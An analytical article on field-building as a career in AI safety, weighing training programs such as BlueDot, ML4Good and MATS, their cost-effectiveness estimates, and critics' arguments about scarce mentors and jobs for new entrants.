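# Field-building as a career in AI safety: the case for it and its critics

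## What field-builders do, and the case Siméon Campos made in 2022

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, through technical research or policy. Field-building means recruiting people into that effort, training them and connecting them with one another, for instance by running a course, a fellowship or a student group. Direct work means doing the research, engineering or policy oneself. Many people could do either, and people in the field disagree about which they should choose. Defenders of field-building say one good organiser can add several researchers. Some critics reply that the field already has more beginners than it can supervise or employ. Others think growth lowers the field's quality and supplies staff to the companies building powerful AI.

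Some funders call this work capacity-building. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety, has a team for it. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal writes that the team's job is to increase the amount of talent working to prevent global catastrophes, which now mostly means working on AI.

### The jobs

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours counts itself among the field-builders, so it has a stake in the matter, but its guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* has a useful list of jobs. Some field-builders write a curriculum and teach it in an online seminar, while others match newcomers with mentors. Research managers keep technical researchers focused and supported without necessarily leading their research, and events organisers deal with vendors and invitations. Students run university groups, which can bring in a lot of people but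 fall apart easily without strong organisers. Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving or Longview Philanthropy decide which of these projects get money. The guide also includes podcasts and videos about AI risk, on the grounds that they are often a person's first contact with the subject.

The border with direct work is blurry. A professor who spends most of the week on research may still train dozens of students, and a policy expert who drafts a well-known bill introduces the subject to many officials. 80,000 Hours accepts that for someone with exceptional prospects in direct work, this kind of side effect could be the best field-building open to them, provided they actually put effort into it. (A professor who doesn't care for mentoring won't develop much talent.)

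### The usual route in

Training programs for aspiring technical researchers have settled into a rough order. The 2026 guide *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* sets it out in four levels.

The first step is BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses of five or six days that explain the main risks and lines of research and are easy to get into. Bootcamps come next. ML4Good's lasts about a week and suits beginners. ARENA's lasts a month and is much more demanding. Its participants do programming exercises in deep learning, the transformer architecture behind current language models, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. People can also work through ARENA's material at home, and many mentors at later stages assume that applicants know it.

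After that a newcomer looks for a fellowship, a selective program of about three months in which small teams do a research project under a mentor. SPAR is the default entry point. It is part-time, unpaid and online, so people can do it alongside a job, and it accepted about 20% of people who applied to several projects in autumn 2025. MATS is full-time, paid and in person, and accepted about 5% of applicants for summer 2026. The guide treats a place at that level as more or less a research job. It estimates, admittedly from anecdotal evidence, that the median person who gets one has a first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference or something equivalent.

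Other accounts describe the same sequence. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* advises programs to send inexperienced applicants to BlueDot, ARENA and SPAR first, because they would have little chance of getting into MATS. BlueDot Impact's course page *Technical AI Safety* lists ARENA, SPAR and MATS among the places where alumni go next, and BlueDot's staff look for promising participants and introduce them to the people who run fellowships. But a machine-learning researcher with several publications can go straight to MATS or a job, and people heading for policy have their own fellowships. For a technical newcomer, the whole transition takes several months if it goes well, and more typically a year or longer.

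### How many people there are

80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2017, and over a thousand in 2025. It draws on Benjamin Todd's estimate for 2017 and Stephen McAleese's counts from 2022 and 2025.

The 2025 count covers people at organisations that work on AI safety, so it misses a university researcher who works on safety full-time but belongs to no such organisation. It comes to about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two half-time people count as one, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published output, then made an intuitive guess for each organisation. The count probably gives too much weight to a few broad institutes. It also includes some field-builders, such as the 20 FTEs listed for MATS under technical work.

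The growth rate is less certain than the total. McAleese's 2022 count was about 400, which would mean growth of about 40% a year since then, but the later list also includes more organisations, so part of the rise comes from better searching. His fitted curve for technical staff gives 21% a year. This is probably too low, because the curve assumes that every organisation has had its current number of staff since it was founded, which overstates the early totals.

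The guide's own numbers also seem inconsistent. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021 and that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. If the field had only 1,100 people, almost all of them would be BlueDot graduates, which is hard to believe. Either the field is a good deal larger than that or the BlueDot figure uses a looser definition of "AI safety role", and probably both are true. The field has clearly grown a lot since 2017, but "over a thousand" is best read as a minimum.

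### Campos's four claims

Siméon Campos was making the case for field-building when the field still had about 400 people. He had co-founded EffiSciences, a French non-profit that began in January 2022 and worked on AI safety, biological risks and climate change. Trazzi interviewed him in October 2022 for *The Inside View*, a podcast about AI (Trazzi, 2024). Four of the interview's segment headings concern field-building: that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, needs 10,000 people; that AI governance and field-building were very neglected; that students are more likely than others to change their minds; and that bootcamps are the better medium of outreach.

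Together, these points make the case that the field is much too small, hardly anyone is trying to enlarge it, students are the easiest people to win over, and a camp is the way to do it.

Ten thousand people was about 25 times the size of the whole field in 2022, more than 30 times its technical side, and about nine times the 2025 figure. The field would reach that size around 2032 if it kept growing at 40% a year, or around 2037 at 21%. Those dates fit poorly with the rest of the interview, which Trazzi presented as being about short timelines, the view that AI systems of roughly human ability could arrive within a few years. Somebody who believes that can't wait for academia to train people slowly. Recruits would have to become useful fast, and a lot depends on whether a short camp can make that happen.

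### What EffiSciences got for its money

The closest thing to a test of the last two claims is a report on EffiSciences' first year. Dana, Ségerie and Berthet wrote it in June 2023, with help from Campos and others. By then the organisation's AI safety unit had reached 700 students, 30 of whom were shifting their careers towards AI safety research or field-building. The unit had tried most of the formats a student organiser might think of, which makes the comparison between them interesting.

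| Format | Who came | What the organisers counted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ML4Good bootcamp | 36 participants in two camps | 16 highly involved |
| Accredited university course | 40 students in three courses | 5 looking to build their skills, 2 due to teach the course |
| EffiSciences' own hackathons | 150 students in two events | 3 highly involved |
| Talks | 250 students | about 10 still in contact |
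| Self-study groups | 20 students in four groups | little progress |

The bootcamp came out well ahead. For ten days, two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees lived in a rented lodge in the countryside. In the first part, the trainees programmed for about seven hours a day, starting with the basics of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and then building a transformer from scratch. They spent the evenings on talks and reading about AI safety, and the last days on small projects. Dana and colleagues came to think that most of the value did not come from the technical teaching, and that it mattered at least as much to get people started and show them that they could be doing meaningful work within two years.

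Of the campers, 44% became highly involved, compared with 2% of the students at the hackathons. The formats explain less of this gap than it seems, because people who give up ten days for a camp are already keener than those who turn up to a hackathon, and the organisers regarded their one-day trainings as a good filter for choosing campers. The camps' apparent advantage also falls from about twentyfold to about twofold when measured by cost. The hackathons cost about €12,000, or €4,000 for each person who became highly involved, while the camps cost about €900 per participant, or roughly €2,000 for each one who did.

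The organisers also estimated what the camps had added. Their unit was the "counterfactual full-time equivalent": how much full-time work on AI safety the participants would do in the coming months that they would not have done without EffiSciences. They credited the two camps with 7.4. The cost per FTE follows directly:

36 participants × €900 = €32,400

€32,400 ÷ 7.4 ≈ €4,400 per FTE

Dana and colleagues don't specify whether the €900 includes anyone's time, and it may well include little or none. EffiSciences had about 20 volunteers and 4 employees, and the camps took a great deal of work before and during them. In ML4Good's later budgets, a camp for about 20 people has cost around €30,000 on average, with pay for teachers and assistants as the largest item. At that rate of €1,500 a head, the two early camps would have cost about €54,000, or €7,300 per FTE.

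Either sum is small next to a researcher's yearly salary, so the weak point is the 7.4 figure rather than the cost. The organisers estimated it for their own students, without a comparison to similar people who didn't attend, and it covers only the coming months rather than a career. They counted people who were still studying or writing blog posts as "highly engaged", along with people who had internships or policy jobs. If half of these participants would have entered the field anyway, the cost per FTE doubles. If most of them stay for twenty years, the cost per year of work becomes very small. The 7.4 also excludes any results from the camps that EffiSciences helped others start in Switzerland and Germany, which would raise it.

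### Clogged pipelines, and ML4Good since

In the same report, Dana and colleagues warned that existing pipelines were "clogged". They found it hard to get their trainees to take the last step into research, mostly because many could not find a first internship or program. Students who took the university course, which was taught in France's most prestigious AI master's program, looked for internships in the country and found none related to safety. Members of the self-study groups, mostly former campers, also had trouble continuing on their own. They were allowed to ask for help but rarely did, and several soon gave up for lack of time and motivation.

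The organisers concluded that field-builders should concentrate on a very small number of exceptionally able or motivated people, since only they were likely to get into the field. They also thought EffiSciences should create openings of its own. By June 2023 it had taken on one research intern, and it hoped to offer more internships and perhaps start a research lab in Paris.

Campos himself has moved towards direct work. His Foresight Institute biography, *Simeon Campos*, describes him as president and founder of SaferAI, which works on AI auditing and risk management, and as a participant in writing international and European standards.

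ML4Good has grown into an organisation separate from its parent. It runs a technical track and a governance and strategy track, and pays for participants' teaching, food and lodging. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025) records a grant of $140,382 in January 2025, after earlier support in May 2024. The notice for its *Spring '26 bootcamps* offered places in France, Germany, South Africa and Canada, and the organisation scheduled four more camps in Britain and France for September and October 2026. A typical round has drawn 130 to 150 applications for about 20 places.

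ML4Good's first camps drew mainly on students, as Campos would have advised. It now wants working professionals too, partly because its board expects powerful AI soon and would like people who can contribute without going through several fellowships first, and partly because people with work experience are easier to place in jobs.

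## The argument that field-building multiplies a career, and the evidence for it

To put a price on its camps, EffiSciences had to guess what the students would have done otherwise. The general argument for field-building depends on the same kind of guess about whole careers. Asya Bergal gives the simple version in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (March 2026). Someone can spend a little time on direct work, or use that time to persuade an equally talented friend to do direct work for life. The second option nearly doubles what the persuader achieves, because it adds the friend's whole career and takes hardly any time from the persuader's own.

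Bergal calls this the naive case and names two premises behind it. One concerns how good the persuader's own direct work would have been, and the other how easy it is to persuade people of similar ability. Both fit into one line:

careers added = people reached × share who enter the field × share of those entries the program caused × value of each entrant relative to one's own work

In the example of the friend, every term is 1. For a real program, the first two terms can be counted, and most of the disagreement is about the other two. The third term depends partly on time. If a program gets someone into the field a year early, and that person then works in it for ten years, the program has caused roughly a tenth of a career. The last term can be small. 80,000 Hours thinks talent is heavy-tailed, meaning the best people get far more done than their peers. Someone who would do ten times as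 much good as a typical recruit has to cause ten extra careers to break even.

Bergal therefore thinks that many of the people who only just get hired at the larger safety organisations could found or help build a field-building organisation, and would do more good there. Her examples of these employers include RAND, a think tank, Anthropic's safety teams, and METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour. She admits that she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work, so this is an intuition, though several of her colleagues share it. She once split her time between technical grants and capacity-building, and moved to capacity-building because it seemed several times more valuable, perhaps ten times. She thinks technical opportunities look much better now than in 2021, which presumably narrows the gap.

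Bergal put her claim to Buck Shlegeris, who runs the technical safety group Redwood Research. Shlegeris didn't know how many of those hires had the ability to lead a field-building organisation, but thought that anyone who did should strongly consider it. He also said that a rule of thumb against working on MATS in its early days would have been badly wrong.

Readers of the essay also argued about whether new recruits have enough time left to contribute. One, who expected AI to outdo top human experts around 2028, guessed that half of the people who started in AI safety over the following year would never catch up with AI systems at research. Another replied that some university students do useful work within a year of getting involved. If that is typical, recruiting can still multiply a career's impact under short timelines. But if a newcomer needs two years of training and only three remain,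 each recruit adds one year of work, and an experienced researcher who stops to recruit gives up work they could have done immediately.

### The BlueDot calculation

On their recruitment page, BlueDot Impact's staff call the gap between AI's progress and the growth of the safety and security workforce "the most dangerous mismatch of our time". They plan to close it by running courses, giving grants for career changes and helping exceptional people into jobs.

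80,000 Hours uses BlueDot as its main example of the multiplier. It sets the 7,000 people reached, and the nearly 1,000 of them now in safety roles, against a team of just seven. Suppose the courses caused 10% of these moves:

7,000 × 1/7 × 10% × 1 = 100 careers

That is about 14 careers for each member of staff. The 10% is only an illustration, so it is worth trying lower values.

| Share of entries BlueDot caused | Careers added | Careers added per staff member |
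|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 14 |
| 1% | 10 | 1.4 |
| 0.7% | 7 | 1 |

At 0.7%, the seven staff only replace themselves. This bar is very low, even though it is overstated by counting seven whole careers for a team that has existed only since 2021. However, the seven exclude the course facilitators, who do much of the teaching. If the average recruit is worth half as much as a BlueDot employee would have been in direct work, the bar rises to 1.4%. BlueDot Impact's *About us* page now lists 20 staff and more than 10,000 people trained. With 20 staff and still only 1,000 roles, the bar would be 2%.

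The count of a thousand roles probably uses a loose definition, since it nearly equals McAleese's count of the whole field. BlueDot Impact puts the field at "a few thousand" people on its website, where it also advertises that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the term. A quarter of 10,000 would be 2,500 people, more than twice McAleese's total. BlueDot also teaches biosecurity, and some of its alumni work at AI companies, where their jobs may not be in safety. If only half of the thousand roles add to AI safety work, every figure in the table halves and the break-even share doubles to 1.4%. An error of that size would weaken the argument much less than a mistake about causation would.

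BlueDot's 2022 alignment course provides some evidence on whether field-building causes people to enter AI safety. Its staff offered places to 342 people, 18 of whom they judged to be already working on AI safety. By early 2024 they counted 123 who were doing so more or less full-time. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already wanted to enter the field when they applied. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career, and the staff believed that most of them would not be in AI safety without the course. So at most 16% of the 123 were there because of the course, somewhat above the share in 80,000 Hours' illustration, not counting any credit for speeding up the other 85. At £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20.

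These are the organisers' own judgements, based on application forms and a survey. Someone who hadn't planned a career in AI safety in January 2022 could easily have decided on one after ChatGPT came out that November. But the causal share falls below 0.7% only if all 20 would have entered the field anyway and the course hardly sped up anyone else's entry. It seems very likely that BlueDot's staff have more than replaced themselves, provided their recruits do work of similar value.

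That figure is an average over the whole team, but a person deciding whether to apply needs to know what one more employee would add. The addition could be far less than 14 careers if the courses would run nearly as well without that person.

### What people in the field remember

Bergal's main evidence on persuasion is a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Coefficient Giving asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. Bergal reports that 60% named at least one program or organisation that her team was funding. University groups were the most common answer, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20% and the conferences of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, at 12%. The writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential voice on AI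 risk, were named by 11%.

Only six people (2%) named MATS, but this doesn't mean it had little effect on its participants. Few of the respondents could have attended, because MATS started in the winter of 2021–22 and the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022. University groups, by contrast, had been recruiting for years.

The survey is good evidence that people who end up in the field pass through these programs and value them, but much weaker evidence that the programs caused them to enter it. Coefficient Giving surveyed people already in or near the field, not students who attended the same groups and went into other careers. It had no comparison group of equally interested people who had never joined a program or group, and respondents had to reconstruct their motives from memory. Bergal notes that her team found some respondents through field-building organisations, and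 that people may have thought of Coefficient Giving's grantees because Coefficient Giving was asking. Her team tries to correct for this when it uses the data.

She also collected personal accounts, which she describes as partly cherry-picked, that show the difference between redirecting a career and speeding one up. Neel Nanda, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, was fairly sure he would go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours at university convinced him to stop waiting for certainty and find out what safety work was like. The call also put him in touch with researchers, including some he already knew but hadn't thought to approach. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, would probably have ended up in that field anyway, but thinks a grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner. Both would presumably list a program among their top four influences, but in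 the formula Nanda's might count as most of a career and Hazell's as a year or two.

### Alumni figures and the missing comparison

Fellowships usually offer placement rates as evidence. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs in 2024, and 78% of respondents were doing alignment research, 49% in a job or internship and 29% independently. Only 72 people responded, or 46% of those alumni, so the share among all of them could be anywhere from 36%, if no nonrespondents were doing alignment research, to 90%, if all of them were. In its call for applications for summer 2026, MATS reports that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security and about 10% are co-founders of AI safety startups. By then, 446 people had been through the program.

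MATS's high placement rates may mostly reflect good selection, since it chooses people who were likely to succeed. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend, a finding that Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, highlights in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026). People keen enough to do a research fellowship unpaid are the ones most likely to have found another way into the field.

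Thomas-Walters looked for better evidence at 17 programs, including MATS, BlueDot, ARENA and SPAR. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. Jamie Bernardi, a former organiser of BlueDot's courses, wrote in 2024 that people sign up because they are already interested, so the organisers will never know which of their later steps the course caused.

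She proposes a cheap test that compares applicants who just made a program's cut-off with those who just missed it. Most programs score their applicants and turn many away, and the two groups are probably about equally able. Selectors do seem to be bad at fine distinctions. When one senior researcher looked back at 60 junior ones, the two who had done best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". If the accepted group is much more likely to be working full-time on AI safety eighteen months later, the program probably made the difference. Economists have used this method to study early-career research grants and start-up accelerators. Most cohorts are too small for a study of their own, so several programs would have to pool their data.

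In the discussion of Thomas-Walters' post, Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field sooner, and does not aim to be the sole reason for each hire. Anyone with a better offer would presumably take it, since a fellowship carries less prestige than a full-time job. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. He resisted choosing fellows by lottery, because mentors volunteer their time and want to pick their own people. This is a fair objection to a randomised trial, but not to a study of past applicants, which wouldn't affect who gets a place.

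A harder problem is that a few exceptional participants may account for most of a program's value. An ML4Good organiser guessed that the top three in a camp often achieve more than the other twelve combined. Comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cut-off would miss these top participants. Thomas-Walters replied that they are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right, and finding out would require data on the whole range of applicants. After her audit, ML4Good published its own impact assessment, and it intends to compare participants with rejected applicants for its next cohort.

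### What an added researcher costs

Two older attempts to price field-building show how far the answer depends on the causal share. The organisers of AI Safety Camp, a part-time program in which small teams work on a research project, commissioned one from the consultancy Arb Research, whose directors included alumni of the camp. Arb traced 101 participants in three online camps. It found 21 who had published on AI afterwards but not before, and after setting aside those with earlier research experience, it was left with 8 who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. From this it estimated that 5–10% of participants became researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. A camp for about 100 people cost between $60,000 and $300,000, so the middle estimates were:

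$60,000 ÷ 5 = $12,000 per added researcher

$300,000 ÷ 10 = $30,000 per added researcher

Either figure is less than the roughly $80,000 that Arb calculated it costs to fund one safety researcher for a year. But someone then has to pay the new researcher's salary, so the camp is good value only if that money is available.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building non-profit, built a more elaborate model. It measures research in years of work by an average research scientist on a problem as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). The modellers estimated how each program would change participants' research over a career, weighted a professor ten times as heavily as a scientist, and valued research 20% less for each year it came later. For comparison, they included two ways of paying someone to study trojans, which are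 hidden behaviours that a trigger can set off in a model.

| What the money pays for | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| One scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
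| One PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

Readers objected to the last two rows, asking how one scientist could do 84 years of research in a year. The modellers had assumed a scientist with ten times the average ability, working on a topic ten times as relevant as the reference. Multiplying these gives 100, which discounting reduces to 84. With a scientist of average ability, the figure per million dollars falls from 170 to 17, so the baseline favours direct work.

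The top row is much harder to believe. One commenter worked through the code and found that the social event was supposed to yield about half a research year per attendee. The Center had counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee. Its staff had asked practitioners how far each event would shift people's research, and admitted that this was not a robust way to estimate such an important number.

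The Center's results for student programs are less favorable to field-building. Research stipends for undergraduates produced an estimated 340 research years per million dollars, and a well-run university group produced 140. The Atlas Fellowship, an expensive program for high-school students, produced 4.7, which is worse than funding a scientist, even one assumed to have only average ability. The inputs are too uncertain to make the exact ranking reliable. But the best and worst programs differ by a factor of several thousand, so anyone choosing this career should be very careful about which program they join.

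### Taking the job

80,000 Hours reports that good field-builders are hard to hire. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of its three-month policy fellowship. At the same time, it heard from only a few qualified people for a job helping to run the fellowship. Kairos, which runs SPAR, also trains students to organise university groups, but most of those students have gone on to pursue research instead. Kairos and the research centre Constellation estimate that about 2,000 fellows will train in research in 2026, and about 300 in everything else.

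Fellowships ask for less experience than jobs, so the two IAPS numbers aren't directly comparable. The organisations reporting a shortage would also all benefit from more applicants. Still, this evidence bears on what one more employee adds. If IAPS has no good second choice, a capable applicant makes a real difference to whether the fellowship runs well.

Kidd blames the shortage partly on status. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), he argues that researchers get more prestige, better pay and easier access to offices and advisers, so talented people choose research even when they would be better at building organisations. He complains that the 80,000 Hours podcast rarely interviews founders who aren't also researchers. He suspects that the sceptical, cautious people who worry most about AI seldom enjoy starting things.

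Kidd wants the field to grow ten- to a hundredfold in eight years, which would take growth of 33% to 78% a year. Applications to MATS were growing by 80% a year, while the number of researchers it put to work was growing by 25%. At that rate, the number would increase about sixfold in eight years. He concludes that a shortage of training programs and founders is the main constraint. The figures would look much the same if jobs were scarce instead, or if many of the extra applicants were weak. Kidd acknowledges that he has an interest as a field-builder and less evidence than he would like.

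One critic replied that the founders of the best safety organisations also wrote a lot and had thought hard about the problem themselves. Kidd's list of successful founders, many of them in research-heavy roles, fits that reply fairly well. It suggests that some research experience is useful even to someone who plans to leave research. Field-building has gained attention since Kidd wrote, and 80,000 Hours now ranks it among the most important careers for reducing AI risk.

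Its guide describes several personal drawbacks. Outside the field, "I help organise an AI policy fellowship" impresses people less than published research or a job with a senator. Field-builders tend to learn a little about many subjects, have less to show for their work and get less guidance from experienced colleagues. Moving from direct work into field-building is also easier than the reverse, which is a reason for undecided people to try direct work first. There is no standard way in, and few programs train field-builders.

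The median technical job also pays more, although some field-building jobs pay well. A recruiter's advertisement, Jack & Jill's *Head of Talent at BlueDot Impact*, offered $150,000 to $200,000 for a post in San Francisco. But field-builders meet many people, soon see whether a course or event has worked, and can advance quickly if their project grows. 80,000 Hours also expects their social and entrepreneurial skills to be harder to automate than most.

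A reader of Bergal's essay thought many suitable people hold back because field-building doesn't feel like a real career, and suggested that Coefficient Giving insure them against failure. It would pay $2,000 to $5,000 a month, for up to five years, to anyone it had encouraged to try who then failed and couldn't find another decent job. The reader expected few claims, since most people good enough to receive the offer would soon find work.

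People can also try field-building without giving up direct work. The founders of MATS started it on the side while studying full-time at Stanford. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agrees with Bergal that the field does too little capacity-building, but would like researchers themselves to spend more time on it.

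## The criticism that there are too many juniors and too few mentors and jobs

Ryan Greenblatt would like researchers to spend more time on field-building, but the field's worst shortage is of experienced researchers. EffiSciences saw the effects of this shortage in 2023, when many of its trainees couldn't find a first internship. Since then the complaint has grown into a general argument about absorption capacity, the number of newcomers that the field's mentors, managers and employers can supervise and hire in a given period.

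According to this argument, programs train newcomers faster than senior people can supervise them. Employers can't spare senior staff to teach, so they hire only people who need little teaching. The rest never get the experience that would make them senior, which keeps supervisors scarce. If that is right, a field-builder who recruits another hundred students mostly adds to the number of people waiting for mentors and jobs. In the multiplier formula, the share of people reached who enter the field would fall as the number reached rose.

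### What employers told MATS

The main evidence comes from interviews John Teichman conducted for MATS with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. The interviewees said that even with money available, a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality drops, and that an organisation can easily grow faster than its senior staff can cope with. Technical organisations therefore look for people who can set their own research direction and contribute right away. They give more weight to the opinion of a trusted colleague who has worked with the candidate than to degrees, interviews or even publications.

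Teichman describes the results as impressions and gives few counts. Most of the interviews concerned technical work, so the findings on governance are weaker. MATS also has a stake in the findings, because if employers rely on references from people they trust, they have a good reason to hire from fellowships. Teichman also recommends several improvements to fellowships, such as a standard evaluation of each fellow by their mentor.

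Limited supervision held back hiring, and some large organisations that had room for more people couldn't get the posts approved. The leading AI companies mostly use their own engineers to build safety research into products, because that work takes years of industry experience.

The last step of the argument, from selective hiring to a lasting shortage, is an inference. Its force depends on how many juniors each senior supervises and how long juniors take to become senior. Suppose each senior has two juniors, who need four years. A quarter of the juniors qualify each year, so the number of seniors grows by half:

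2 juniors per senior ÷ 4 years = 0.5 new seniors per senior per year

If employers become so choosy that only half of seniors have a junior, the same calculation gives growth of 12.5% a year. The inputs are invented, but the mechanism is realistic. Cautious hiring saves senior people's time now but leaves the field with fewer supervisors later. No single organisation has much reason to prevent this, since the juniors it trains may work elsewhere.

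MATS also sorts the people employers want into three types. Iterators run experiments on an existing research agenda, Connectors create new agendas, and Amplifiers manage and support other people's work. Technical employers currently want Iterators most, but a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, and demand for Amplifiers was already growing. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd said that MATS mostly places its researchers as Iterators.

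### Two thousand fellows and a few hundred jobs

Kairos and Constellation estimate that the number of research fellows in 2026 is between about 2,000 and 2,500. More than 20 programs train these fellows, while about seven train the 300 or so people preparing for other kinds of work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Pivotal Research puts the rate for its own fellowship at around 3%.

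Acceptance rates look worse than they are for any one person, because people apply to many programs. Someone with a 3% chance at each of ten programs would have a 26% chance of getting into at least one if the decisions were independent. (They aren't quite, since the same weakness can get a person rejected everywhere.)

The harder question is what happens to the fellows afterwards. A field of 1,100 people that grows by 25% a year adds

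1,100 × 25% = 275 posts

or one for every seven to nine research fellows. This overstates the gap, partly because 2,000 to 2,500 is a number of places and not of people. Applicants climb a ladder of fellowships, as *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes, so someone who does SPAR in spring and MATS in autumn fills two places. SPAR expects to take well over 500 people in its latest round alone. They take part alongside a degree or a job, and many won't be looking for a new post when they finish.

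The figure for new posts is also too low. A reader of McAleese's count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), thought it had missed dozens of organisations, and McAleese agreed to work on adding those the reader had listed. People who leave the field create vacancies too. Suppose a third of fellowship places go to people who have already done a fellowship that year, and a third of the remaining people don't want a job yet. Then 2,250 places produce 1,000 job-seekers. If the field really has 3,000 people, 25% growth creates 750 new posts, though people who never did a fellowship will also apply for them. These inputs are so uncertain that the shortage of jobs could be severe or fairly mild.

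Placement rates don't settle the matter either. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites alumni data from several programs suggesting that about 80% stay in the field, and its author doubts that the true figure is much higher. But if 80% of 2,250 fellows found new jobs in 2026, that would be 1,800 hires, more than McAleese's count of the entire field. The 80% figure comes from earlier, smaller cohorts, and this year's fellows can't all expect the same success. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, looked up its past participants and found about 80 in full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations. It used a strict definition, and many of the others are probably still studying, but the number is small for programs of this size.

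### Scarce mentors or strict selection

Kidd's growth figures for MATS suggest that the pressure is increasing. Over three years they compound like this:

| | Growth per year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor applications | 2.2× | 10.6× |
| Fellow applications | 1.8× | 5.8× |
| Researchers put to work | 1.25× | 2.0× |

At these rates, the number of applicants per researcher put to work triples in three years. But the first row counts against the claim that mentors are scarce, because applications to mentor are growing faster than applications to be mentored. MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022, but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, 115 people applied to mentor that cohort, and 57 mentors took on 98 fellows. At the same ratio, 115 mentors could have taken on nearly 200 fellows.

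Plenty of people are willing to mentor, but MATS turns most of them down on the advice of a committee of experts, since a weak mentor can waste a fellow's summer. Good mentors may still be scarce, but how scarce depends on how strict the committee is. Money also limits the number of places. For autumn 2026, MATS (2026) offers each fellow $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, or about $30,000 over ten weeks before housing, meals and travel. MATS is moving to three cohorts a year to expand its capacity.

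This is consistent with what employers told Teichman. A MATS mentor takes one or two people for ten weeks, whereas an employer has to supervise a new hire for years. Many researchers would be happy to mentor for ten weeks, but their organisations have nobody free to supervise a new hire.

### Rejected applicants and unfilled posts

Chris Clay argued in August 2025 that the programs were also too focused on training researchers. Clay had finished a selective fellowship for people about to start university, then spent six months applying to others without success. Clay found that only three of more than 20 full-time fellowships were for people who didn't want to become researchers. Employers treat a research fellowship as a sign of commitment, so would-be managers and advocates first have to compete for one on research ability. Clay suggested that someone rejected for being in the 94th percentile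 for research might have been in the 99th for government work.

An experienced hiring manager replied that preferring researchers often makes sense. This person would choose a researcher who had moved into management over a manager with an MBA, because the researcher could learn to manage people adequately on the job, while the manager couldn't learn enough of the technical side to set priorities. Clay was persuaded. But the argument applies mainly to managers of technical teams, and much less to people who organise events, recruit staff or lobby politicians.

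More recent interviews with 18 professionals who had tried to move into AI safety, and with seven people who hire or match candidates, suggest that the problem affects experienced people too. The professionals had 15 years of experience on average. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven of the professionals eventually felt unable to keep trying. Meanwhile, organisations left posts open for months, including some that had drawn hundreds of applications. One post drew 670.

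Employers can reject many applicants and still have unfilled posts if most applicants aren't good enough. Kairos and Constellation think this has happened with generalists, the people who run programs, operations and organisations. From their own hiring and talks with employers, they report that a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. Other posts may attract hundreds of applications, but five or fewer from people who are competent and committed and know enough about AI safety. One employer in the interviews had similarly seen candidates with impressive CVs do surprisingly badly in work trials.

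Another employer, however, saw at least 20 people in every round who looked ready to advance. Employers may disagree partly because they define "qualified" differently. Five of the people on the hiring side described screening candidates' values by asking which events and programs they had attended, or by judging how well they knew the community's vocabulary. An excellent hospital operations manager could easily fail such a test.

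Employers may also be looking in too few places. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* claims that there are almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community, apart from organisers in effective altruism. When a reader questioned this, the author replied that such people exist but are hard to find, which is a much weaker claim. Another reader disputed that they are hard to find, arguing that the environmental and labour movements, among others, have decades of organising experience and that many of their networks are on sites such as LinkedIn. If so, a good recruiter might solve much of the problem.

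Some rejections are errors. According to the review, even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, and staff who face thousands of applications can't spend long on each. Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, while others turn away near misses they would have taken with more space. Passing these applicants from one program to another would help both. Kairos is testing a shared database for this purpose with MATS and Constellation.

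### Field-building jobs that could ease the shortage

Many defenders of field-building accept that the field can absorb only so many people, and see this as a reason to do more field-building of the right kind. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research after taking part in MATS, argued in 2023 that existing organisations weren't growing fast enough to hire the talented people available, so the field needed more organisations. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the number founded each year in the low tens. If 30 new organisations each hired five people, they would add 150 jobs.

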